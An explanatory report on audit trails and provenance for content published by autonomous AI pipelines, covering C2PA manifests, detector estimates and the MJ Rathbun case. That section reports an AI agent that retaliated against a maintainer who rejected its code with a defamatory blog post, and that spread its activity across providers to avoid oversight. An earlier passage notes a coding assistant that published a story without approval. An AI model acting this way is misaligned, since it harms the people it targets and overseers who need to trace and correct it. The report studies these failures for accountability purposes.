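# Audit trails for content published by autonomous AI systems

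## What is an autonomous publishing pipeline, and what should its audit trail record?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct how something happened and who authorised it. Banks keep audit trails for payments, and hospitals keep them for changes to patient files. Publishers have needed them less, because a reporter and an editor normally handled each newspaper article and could answer questions about it afterwards. AI systems can now research, write and publish articles, posts, images and videos with little or no human prompting for each item, so there may be no one to ask. Engineers, legislators and news organisations are still working out what records should accompany such content. Two of their main tools are C2PA, an open standard for signed records of where a file came from, and the European Union's AI Act, which requires disclosure of some AI-generated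 material.

An autonomous publishing pipeline is a chain of software in which AI selects, produces and publishes content without a person prompting or approving each item. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. Some of the best-described cases are in local and general news. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database of about 30 outlets built around AI from the start. Some have an editor who reads every story, while others leave almost all of the editorial process to software.

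### From trigger to later edits

A run begins with a trigger, which may be a time of day, a new document or a person's request. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news outlet, two agents (AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) start gathering news independently each morning, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. RuntimeWire, an American outlet, can start a run when a person spots a possible story. Its founder, Ryan Merket, noticed a disclosure in the transcript of a live conference talk, judged it newsworthy and fed it to the system. A first version went live about six minutes later, Kahn reports.

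The software then gathers its sources. The Santa Clara Summary, an AI-generated newspaper about one Californian city's government, fetches schedules, agendas and transcripts from the city's online records system. Citizen Portal, a company that sells access to AI-generated articles about public meetings, draws on around 18,000 municipalities, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Errors can enter at this stage, before a model writes anything. Nicholas De Leon, a Consumer Reports journalist who built the Tucson Daily Brief, turns streamed audio of council meetings into transcripts. The transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, according to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026).

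Generation often takes more than one pass. In Santa Clara, Anthropic's Claude first extracts structured notes from the transcript, and the system then turns the notes into news articles. A wrong figure may therefore come from the transcript, the notes or the final writing, and tracing it requires all three.

Automated checks come next, either before or after publication. At Redazione Zero, separate AI verifiers check the facts and block publication if they detect an error. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and safeguards but does not select, review or approve stories. Daily News, a newer venture by the founder of Citizen Portal, publishes each article and then uses AI to score it for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*.

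Operators who keep a person involved usually have them review content just before publication. Aspen Digital describes how the European publisher Mediahuis is testing a chain of agents that scan parliamentary feeds, draft, check facts and review for legal risk, with a human editor making the final decision. The Fix's *How The Jersey Bee uses AI to deliver local news more effectively* (2025) describes a similar order at a small local outlet, where editors refine the AI's draft before automations send it to newsletters, the website and Instagram. Neither pipeline is fully autonomous. However, content can still be published without approval when an operator intends to approve everything. De Leon's coding assistant once published a feature on proposed school closures without his specific approval, including a school that the district had already taken off its list.

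The last step is change after publication, which is easy to forget. A person or program may correct the text, swap the headline or delete the page, but copies made earlier stay the same.

A person can be absent from any of these steps, and the pattern can differ between two items on the same site, so each item has to have its own record. On the Tucson Daily Brief, a council report names the model that drafted it and the person who edited it, a restaurant permit listing involved no model, and nobody reads the assembled morning roundup before it goes out. At Daily News, 34 of 45 publications have a human editor, and the other 11 carry a notice that they have none yet. But the editors may make as many or as few decisions as they like, so readers learn little about any one article from knowing that its publication has an editor.

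### An example, and the parties in it

In an invented example, a local news site in an EU country turns council papers into 400 articles a day. Each night its software downloads new agendas, minutes and reports. A language model bought from an outside developer writes the articles, a second program checks names and figures against the papers, and the site publishes them. A regional news network, the site's syndication partner, republishes some of them under its own masthead. The company employs two editors. If each worked eight hours and did nothing else, they would have 2.4 minutes per article. Editors rarely have a day free of other work. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI policy at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, describes in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* how AI governance falls to newsroom managers whose days are already full. So the two editors read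 only the few dozen articles that the software flags as sensitive, and the rest are published unread. One of the unread articles reports that a committee has approved €40,000 to repair the roof of a swimming pool.

Five kinds of party help produce or distribute that article. The model provider develops the language model and sells access to it. The operator is the company that runs the site, and it chose the model, wrote the instructions and set the schedule. The publisher is whoever issues the article under its own name, which here means the operator and, for the copies it takes, the syndication partner. The host stores the pages on its servers. Many readers find the article on platforms, such as search engines and social networks.

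In practice, it can be hard to identify the operator. Daily News editors pay at least $299 a month to run a local paper on the company's software, as a kind of franchise. The company runs much of the system, while the editor puts out the paper. Which of them is the operator depends on who controls the instructions and the schedule, and an outsider cannot tell that from the front page.

### Labels, markings, provenance records, logs and trails

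A label is a visible or audible notice, meant for ordinary readers, that AI made or altered the content. Coastside News, a community-owned publisher in California, runs its AI-generated meeting reports in a clearly labelled section called "Coastie". Readers can see from the label that AI wrote the reports, but not how people check them. The chief executive told News Machines that the human check is mostly correcting the spelling of proper names, with further corrections from people who attended the meetings.

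A marking is a machine-readable sign of AI origin, meant for software such as the systems platforms use to sort incoming posts. Weekly (2026) proposed one for web pages, an `ai-disclosure` attribute with the values `none`, `ai-assisted`, `ai-generated` and `autonomous`. According to Search Engine Journal, `autonomous` means AI-generated without human oversight, while `ai-generated` covers work with human prompting or review. The swimming-pool story would carry the value `autonomous`. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, a forum that the web's main standards body hosts but does not endorse, has been discussing a similar syntax. But anyone can add the attribute or give it the wrong value, and Weekly describes the scheme as voluntary declaration, in contrast to C2PA's cryptographic verification. A watermark is also a marking, embedded imperceptibly in the content itself.

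Someone who receives a copy and wants to know its history, such as the syndication partner or a fact-checker, needs a provenance record that shows where the content came from and what happened to it on the way. *Public content provenance for organizations*, written jointly by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that provenance supplies facts about the content's history and leaves the audience to judge whether the content is true. The document does not count watermarking as a provenance mechanism.

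An internal log serves the operator's own engineers. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. The example site's log would show that a program downloaded a file at 02:14 and that the model returned 3,100 characters at 02:16. Those entries would help an engineer find a fault, but they would be almost no help to a councillor who complains about the article.

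Security specialists often use "audit log" and "audit trail" as synonyms. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, does so, but its definition requires more than a list of events. The trail must be independently verifiable and sufficient to reconstruct a transaction "from inception to final results". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a trail that also links technical events to approvals, waivers and the people who gave them, in a form that exposes tampering. The trail's readers are outsiders with a reason to ask, such as a regulator, a court or an auditor, and the operator's own staff two years later.

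*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of records for AI agents in general: secured logs for the operator and, on top of them, a ledger where users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. In a publishing pipeline, the closest equivalent to a user is the operator, so readers can't see either layer unless the operator publishes some of the records.

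### Hashes, signatures and certificates

An outsider can rely on a trail only if alterations show, and three tools from cryptography do most of that work.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns any input, whether a word or a film, into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins `2cf24dba`, while the hash of "Hello" begins `185f8db3`. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to an unknown article, or feasibly find a second text with the same hash. If the site stores the hash of the swimming-pool story and someone later changes €40,000 to €400,000, recalculating the hash will give a different result. Ojewale and colleagues use the same property to protect a whole log by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that a deletion or a quiet edit breaks the chain from that point on.

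A hash does not protect against someone who replaces both the article and its stored hash. The site needs a digital signature to detect this. Its software computes the signature from the hash using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the site publishes. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly this data.

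The syndication partner still has to know whose public key it is using. It can find this in a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a given public key belongs to a given organisation. A certificate authority is a company or public body that checks identities. The partner computes the article's hash, tests the signature with the public key, and reads in the certificate that the key belongs to the company behind the news site.

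These records do not show whether the story is true. Rusconi's *AI agents and cryptographic hashes* describes ProofPress, a newsroom of twelve AI agents that monitors about 4,000 sources and seals each article with a hash. Andrea Cinelli, who is behind the Italian venture, says that it "makes the news true, transparent and fake-proof". The seal can show that nobody has changed an article since it was sealed, but a false article can be sealed in the same way.

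A further weakness is that an operator who signs its own record is vouching for itself, even though it has the most to hide. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security calls this "self-signing". A trusted timestamp, in which an outside service certifies that a hash existed at a certain time, is a partial remedy. The example site could still record a falsehood at 02:16, but it could not invent the entry after the councillor's complaint and backdate it.

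### Four questions and the fields that answer them

An audit trail should let an outsider establish, for any item, who initiated it, which model produced it, which instructions and sources the model worked from, and what review took place. Bengio and colleagues similarly want to know which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* presents a toolkit for recording how much of the work the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit assumes that a person fills in a form, but at 400 articles a day the pipeline has to record this information itself, as each event happens.

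| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who initiated the item? | Type and time of the trigger; the agent or software account that acted; the person who authorised the schedule or rule; the date and limits of that authorisation |
| Which model? | Provider, model name and exact version; settings; the task of each model where several took part, including those that only checked |
| Which instructions and sources? | Version of the prompt and editorial rules, with the author of the last change; address, retrieval time and hash of each source; intermediate notes; calls to outside tools |
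| What review? | Each automated check and its result; name or role of any human reviewer; start and end times; hash of the version reviewed; changes made; decision; an explicit "none" where nobody looked |

Each entry also needs an item identifier, a version number, a time and the hash of the text as published. The core format of Ojewale and colleagues has most of the general fields: an event number, a timestamp, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for model, dataset and deployment, the linking hashes and an optional signature. But it tracks models through their lifecycle and has no dedicated field for an article, so a publisher who adopted it would have to add one.

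The first question is hard to answer for a scheduled run because nobody initiates the swimming-pool story itself; somebody authorised a rule months ago that led to it. Bylines are little help. The Santa Clara Summary credits its articles to "Chip Scripps", an AI reporter, and Daily News credits desks. RuntimeWire puts Merket's name on everything because he answers for everything. That at least gives a complainant a person to write to, but the byline is the same whether he picked the story or the system published it automatically. The authorisation can also become outdated. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents may keep running after the session in which someone authorised them, and that organisations need a policy on whether the permission expires, passes to someone else or needs renewal. If the employee who set the nightly schedule has left the company, a trail that still names her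 doesn't identify anyone currently in charge.

The audit trail should identify the model more specifically than by its brand name, since providers patch and retrain the systems behind that name. Instructions often change even more frequently, so Ojewale and colleagues would give every prompt and safety rule a version number and record who changed it and when. The trail should also store a hash of each source along with its address, because a council can replace a document without changing the link.

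Even a complete answer to the third question can't establish cause, because an audit trail shows only sequence, as Ojewale and colleagues concede. The site can prove that the committee's report was among the model's inputs at 02:15, but not that the figure of €40,000 came from it. A direct pointer to the source lets readers check themselves. Civic Sunlight, which sends out AI-written newsletters about town meetings in Maine and elsewhere, attaches time-stamped links to the source video, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

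The review fields must distinguish approval of publishing rules from approval of a particular text. Salmeri gives the first kind for Redazione Zero, and a Mediahuis editor gives the second. Both are decisions by a responsible person, so a single field marked "approved" would not show which one was made. The explicit "none" is needed because a blank could mean either that nobody reviewed the item or that the entry was lost. The hash of the reviewed version helps catch a common error, in which the software rewrites the headline after an editor has approved the draft.

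### Versions and corrections

When De Leon discovered the unapproved school-closures story, he pulled it, and a replacement went up at the same address with no note about the earlier version. A parent who returned to the page would have found different facts and no explanation. De Leon now requires explicit approval before the assistant changes anything readers can see, which prevents some errors but does not preserve a page's history.

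An audit trail preserves a story's history by adding entries and never overwriting them. Suppose the swimming-pool story was first published with the figure €400,000, the syndication partner copied it at nine, and an editor corrected the figure at noon. The site should keep both versions with their hashes, the time of the change, the editor's name, the reason, and whether the page carried a correction notice. It should also record who received the first version and when the site alerted them. The partner can then hash its own copy, see that it matches the first version, and correct the figure.

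## What goes wrong when there is no usable record?

Much AI-written content reaches readers with neither a label nor the kind of trail a councillor would need to check the swimming-pool story. Anyone who wants to know whether AI wrote it has to judge from the text alone. Researchers do this with detectors, programs that look for patterns of wording more common in language models' output than in human writing. Nearly every published figure on the volume of AI-written content depends on a detector, so the detector's mistakes affect the figure.

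### How much AI-written content is there?

By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms". Its list had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Software from Pangram Labs, a detection company, flags likely sites, and NewsGuard's analysts remove false positives. To qualify, a site must get a substantial portion of its content from AI, fail to disclose this clearly, and look as if people write it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's public tracker (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis et al.), also requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in articles.

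The content farm News 24 reported in October 2025 that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands appeared alongside the story.

NewsGuard's list is a minimum, because it contains only sites that analysts have found. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 French sites alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. Differences in definitions and search effort could easily explain the gap. NewsGuard also licenses its list to advertisers, which gives it a reason to search hard and perhaps to count generously. There is less doubt that the number of sites is growing. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that DoubleVerify, a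 firm that measures online advertising, found more than five times as many low-quality AI sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Monthly ad requests on such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

Estimates of AI's share of the web range from a tenth to a half, partly because researchers count different pages. The highest figure, in Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), covers only new articles. Graphite, a marketing agency, drew 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive. It ran each one through three commercial AI detectors and averaged the results. Graphite classified 49.9% of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-written, and found that the share had stayed near half since early 2025.

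Graphite measured false positives, where a detector flags human writing, on articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Each detector flagged fewer than 2% of them. Graphite measured false negatives, where a detector misses AI writing, on articles it had generated, and the average miss rates were also below 2%. But it did not test AI drafts that a person had edited, which may be harder to catch. It also kept only pages with a publication date and the hidden code that identifies an article to search engines, so the sample may lean towards sites that seek search traffic. Its 2025 study had relied on a single detector, which had a false-positive rate of 4.2% according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and gave figures 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

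In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English pages from a July 2026 crawl. The sample included pages of any age, and older pages lowered the share. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, it was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, according to Pew's methodology.

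Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, crawled between 2019 and 2026. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, as did 33% of pages solely in English. The English figure is more than three times Pew's, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detection model from Pangram, a month apart.

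Part of the gap comes from a correction. Visokay and colleagues adjust for the detector's errors, while Pew reports the share of pages that it flagged. In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human ones and catches 72% of AI-written ones, the true share is about 13%. Most of the gap between the estimates remains after this correction. The teams also set their thresholds for flagging a page in different ways, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages. Nobody has run both methods on the same pages, so the AI-written share of English pages could plausibly lie anywhere between the two estimates.

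### What detector errors do to the figures

A detector can be accurate enough to estimate how many pages AI wrote but too unreliable to judge a single page. On one standard test set, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open model caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text. The model also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages archived before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web. At those rates, if AI wrote 100 of 1,000 English pages, the model would flag 72 of them and about 40 of the 900 human pages. The total of 112 is close to the true 100 because the false flags partly offset the 28 missed pages, but people would have written more than a third of the flagged pages.

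The rates also vary with the language and length of the text. The same model flagged 28.5% of the old pages that combined English with another language, and it caught only 36% of AI-written text in languages other than English. Short texts are harder to classify than long ones. Pangram's latest commercial model did far better, flagging only 2 of 20,100 old pages, but Pangram charges for it by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could afford it only for checks.

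Another weakness of most of these estimates is that they depend on one company. NewsGuard, Pew and Visokay and colleagues all use Pangram's models, and one of the three models Graphite used was also Pangram's. Visokay and colleagues found that the open and commercial versions tend to miss the same texts, so several studies may agree only because they miss the same texts.

A doubtful flag from an AI detector is hard to contest without a record of how the text was written. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the question was still open when Visokay and colleagues described the case. Dated drafts would at least give a writer some evidence to answer the detector's score.

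### Undisclosed AI in American newspapers

Even American newspapers, which have editors and reputations to protect, rarely disclose their use of AI, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram's commercial detector flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

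False positives explain little of this. The same detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be purely human work. It is less clear how much AI writing the detector missed. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the paper, so a comparison with a rival detector, GPTZero, is useful. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78% of its "AI-generated" ones. Russell and colleagues think the disagreements probably come from articles that mix human and AI writing.

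Russell and colleagues then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found no mention of AI in 193. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two had a policy that banned AI-written content. They also checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and found that 41 contained at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, compared with 5 of 100 articles labelled human-written. A reader who knew which articles came from a model could have treated them with more caution.

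Even when a detector correctly flags an article that mixes human and AI writing, it cannot show whether the reporter used the model to polish sentences or to invent the story. In the Calexico Chronicle, Russell and colleagues found a human-written article with an AI-generated quotation. The person quoted had probably supplied it without the reporter knowing it was AI-generated. They also found the Argonaut, a newspaper that consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of AI reporters. They searched for details about its staff and found none.

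Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show voters who runs a site. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, October 2026) described sites of unknown origin that targeted key US House races. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change to it on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), the change offered a minor speed gain and responded to an issue labelled as a good first task. Shambaugh recognised the submitter as an AI agent and closed the request.

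The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post dated 11 February. The agent had gathered information about Shambaugh and written about 1,100 words portraying him as a prejudiced gatekeeper, with some plain factual errors. It later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online, and the agent went on submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. People could do this without registering a name, so Shambaugh could see the account but not the person behind it. He publicly asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

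While Shambaugh waited, the best evidence was the account's activity on GitHub. Robert Lehmann sent him a method for extracting it, and Shambaugh's *Forensics and More Fallout* (2026) reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It submitted the code, published the attack and apologized during this period, with the attack coming eight hours in.

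Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is hard to explain if a person was typing everything by hand, since people sleep. But it is much weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because an operator could have sent the agent a one-line instruction at any time during those 59 hours and the pattern on GitHub would have looked the same. Shambaugh also compared the times of day, but much of the agent's activity was in reply to other people, so he suspected that the results mostly reflected when American users were awake.

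The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates this to mid-February. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In Shambaugh (2026), *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator describes telling the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, write a blog and set its own reminders for nearly everything. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

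The operator also shared the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, a plain-English file that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session and can rewrite. MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its only prohibitions were against being an "asshole" and leaking private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. He found none of the elaborate tricks that people often use to get past a model's safeguards.

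### How many of the four questions have an answer?

On the day of the attack, outsiders could not answer any of the four questions an audit trail should settle. A week later they had partial answers to all four, nearly all based on one anonymous person's account.

That person is also a partial answer to who initiated the post. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Such a test can show that someone controls an account, but it can't reveal their name or address. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's own blog, which also suggests that the operator controlled the account. Shambaugh noticed that the statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts used straight ones, and inferred that a person had written it in a word processor. The agent's own comments didn't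 settle the question, since one of them mentioned guidance from its operator but also indicated that the agent had deployed itself.

The operator said that the agent switched between several models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything it did. Shambaugh's account names none of them. Each provider's logs, if it kept any, would show only the requests to its own model. One company's model might have read Shambaugh's rejection while another's wrote the attack, and neither company would have had a reason to connect the two. To reconstruct the sequence, an investigator would need records from every provider, or from the computer on which the operator ran the agent.

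The personality file containing the agent's instructions is public, but only as a copy from after the event, with no edit history. The agent had published its own copy, which matched the operator's except that the last several lines were missing. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file. The attack was a foreseeable result of a combative setup if the operator wrote those lines, but if the agent added them, its instructions had drifted while nobody was watching. Shambaugh found evidence for both, with some lines in a clumsy human voice and others that read like AI. A version history showing who changed each line, and when, would have settled the question. Even less is known about the agent's sources, because the GitHub data cover what it did there but not which web pages it read about Shambaugh.

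The operator said that nobody had reviewed the post before publication. This is plausible, given how little supervision the agent received, but it is also convenient for the operator, because someone who never saw the post cannot have approved it. The statement is also unclear. It includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not". Nobody can check this against the messages because the operator did not release a log of them.

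Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had written and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator had directed or approved it, and 5% that a person had written it while posing as an AI or had prompted an AI to write it in an ordinary chat. He cited the speed and breadth of the research, the later apology, and the absence of other attacks as evidence that the agent had acted on its own. The evidence against this was the operator's anonymity, the six-day delay, and a cryptocurrency named after the agent. The cryptocurrency appeared within two hours of the story spreading and could have given someone a financial motive, though he thought opportunistic outsiders had more likely created it. The percentages are his own judgement, and a reader who trusted the operator less could reasonably choose different ones.

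Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario matters little because, either way, personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is largely true for a victim, but the scenario matters a great deal to anyone deciding what the operator did wrong, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to watch for one. The law may draw similar distinctions, and a hobbyist might fall outside some of the EU AI Act's duties because the Act exempts purely personal use.

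The most dependable evidence in the case came from people and companies with no stake in the operator's story. GitHub had recorded the times of the agent's actions, and Willison had described the exchange by 12 February, before the operator said anything. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve the public record.

### When the publisher has a name

The case soon produced a second failure, at an established publisher. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack in an article that included fabricated quotations attributed to Shambaugh. According to Shambaugh, the site admitted within days that AI had generated them, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Checking the quotations against Shambaugh's posts, or asking him, would have caught the error before publication.

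Outsiders didn't need a server log to find someone to complain to about the Ars Technica article, because it had a reporter and a publisher who both wanted to keep readers' trust. More than 1,300 comments appeared under the site's statement. Shambaugh calls this an example of the system working. He compares the two cases and reasonably concludes that identity can matter more than technical detail. He had 59 hours of activity data on MJ Rathbun but nobody to hold to account, while he got an admission and an apology from Ars Technica without any such data.

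Even so, a name did not make up for a poor record of the correction. Ars Technica withdrew the whole article, saying it had not met the site's standards, and some readers concluded that the story of the agent's attack was false. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. If the original had stayed available with the invented quotations marked, readers could have seen that the error was in those quotations, not in the account of the attack.

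A news site can also keep its familiar name after its owner and methods change. Brown Brothers Media buys struggling news sites and turns them into what Futurism, a technology news outlet, calls AI-powered content mills. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists the many sites that Futurism had linked to this little-known company. Each site had a masthead, but reporters had to investigate before readers could learn how many of the sites had the same owner. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company had stopped publishing by the end of September 2026, at least for the time being.

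## How does a signed C2PA record describe AI-generated content?

Shambaugh had to reconstruct MJ Rathbun's actions afterwards from account activity and an anonymous statement. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) wants software to record an item's history while making it, sign the record and attach it to the file. C2PA is a Linux Foundation project with more than 500 members, according to *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026). Version 2.4 of its standard has dedicated fields for AI-generated content, and *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (C2PA, 2026) explains how to fill them in.

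### From assertions to a signature

The smallest part of the record is an assertion, a single statement about the item, such as the time at which a program created it. For the swimming-pool story, the site's publishing software would build the record in five steps:

1. It writes the assertions, which cover when it created the article, with which tool and from which inputs.
2. It computes a hash of the article and stores it in a separate assertion. C2PA calls this the hard binding, and every standard manifest must have exactly one.
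3. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in one document, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature together as a manifest, which it embeds in the file or stores separately as a "sidecar".

If a forger changes the article and replaces its stored hash, this layering reveals the tampering. The new hash alters the assertion that contains it, so the assertion no longer matches the claim. Changing the claim to match would invalidate the signature.

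C2PA (2025) mostly uses existing standards. For example, its certificates are X.509 certificates, the same type that browsers use to check websites.

A manifest can contain two different times. One is the `when` field of an action, which the publishing software fills in from its own clock, which the operator controls. The other is a trusted timestamp on the signature, which a checker can use years later to establish that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing (C2PA, 2026, version 2.3 of the specification).

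### How edits form a chain

Each manifest describes one version of an item. Suppose again that the site published the story with the figure €400,000 and an editor corrected it at noon. The editing software would add a second manifest that points to the earlier version as its parent and records the correction. Both manifests stay in a store, which C2PA's guide calls a Content Credential in non-technical usage. The newest one, the active manifest, describes the current text.

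A reader can test only the active manifest against the article, because the earlier text is usually no longer in the file. The editing software therefore checks the earlier manifest when it opens the article and writes the result into the new manifest. Later readers have to rely on that recorded check, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer for version 2.4. If the syndication partner kept its nine o'clock copy with the manifest attached, it can test the first manifest directly, because that manifest is still the active one in that copy.

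The chain can have gaps for innocent reasons. If someone crops a photograph in a program that does not support C2PA, no manifest records the crop, and whoever signs the next version implicitly vouches for the cropped picture. Software may also summarise part of a long history. An editor may redact an earlier assertion, for example to protect a source, as long as the new claim records the removal.

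### Created, opened and the source type

The first action in a standard manifest must be either `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened`. Software uses `c2pa.created` for a new item, such as a picture a model generates from a text prompt, and `c2pa.opened` when it starts from an existing item. For a new AI-generated item, the `c2pa.created` action must also include the time, the software and a `digitalSourceType`. The values for `digitalSourceType` come from a vocabulary of the IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry.

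| Value | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model made the whole item without existing media as a main input | An AI-generated illustration of a swimming pool |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model altered, corrected or enhanced an item | A photograph of the pool from which AI removed a tree |
| `compositeSynthetic` | The item combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated | A graphic made from a photograph and an AI-generated drawing |
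| `humanEdits` | A person did the work | An editor's correction of the figure |

These definitions suit pictures better than news articles. A model wrote every word of the swimming-pool story, which suggests `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. But the model worked from a council report, which could reasonably count as existing media and a main input.

The guide's examples are also inconsistent. For AI changes to an existing item, one uses `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` and another uses `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. A platform that sorted posts by source type alone could therefore treat a retouched photograph as wholly synthetic. It would have to read the source type together with its action, which distinguishes an item that was "opened, then enhanced" from one that was "created".

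Because each action has its own source type, a manifest can record a model's draft separately from a person's corrections. A detector cannot reliably separate the two in a finished article. An optional `changes` field can also record where an edit was made. In C2PA's examples, it identifies paragraphs 3 to 5 in one section of a PDF, and a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video. Some editing tools cannot record such regions, and the manifest is still valid without them. If the regions are missing, `humanEdits` does not show whether an editor moved a comma or rewrote the story.

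### The AI disclosure assertion

The source type shows that a model was involved but does not identify the model. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification has a separate assertion for identifying it, `c2pa.ai-disclosure`. This assertion can be used only when an action or an ingredient refers to it.

| Field | Content | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| `modelType` | The kind of model, as a standard code | Yes |
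| `modelName` | A name that people can read | No |
| `modelIdentifier` | A unique identifier for the model | No |
| `humanOversightLevel` | The degree of human involvement | No |
| `scientificDomain` | Subject categories from the preprint server arXiv | No |

A reader learns very little from the one mandatory field, the model type. Google (2026) gives `c2pa.types.model.onnx` and `c2pa.types.model.flax` as examples in a schema (a machine-readable list of fields) that matches version 2.4. ONNX is a file format for models and Flax is a programming library, and many unrelated models use each. An operator could therefore supply a valid disclosure without revealing the model's name, developer or version. An operator that rents a model over the internet may not even know the type, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The guide recommends filling in the optional fields where the information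 is available.

The `humanOversightLevel` field matters most for an autonomous pipeline. Google's schema lists three values: `fully_autonomous`, `prompt_guided` and `human_validated`. It describes the field only as the "degree of human intervention", and C2PA's guide describes it similarly. Neither document defines the individual values, so operators have to infer their meanings from the names.

The unread swimming-pool story would most naturally be labelled `fully_autonomous`. But because somebody wrote the site's standing prompt months ago, an operator who preferred a milder description could label all 400 articles `prompt_guided`. The guide's sample applies that value to an image model's output without explaining how much prompting the label requires. `human_validated` is equally vague. It would fit the few dozen articles that the two editors read in full, and perhaps also an article in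 which an editor checked only the spelling.

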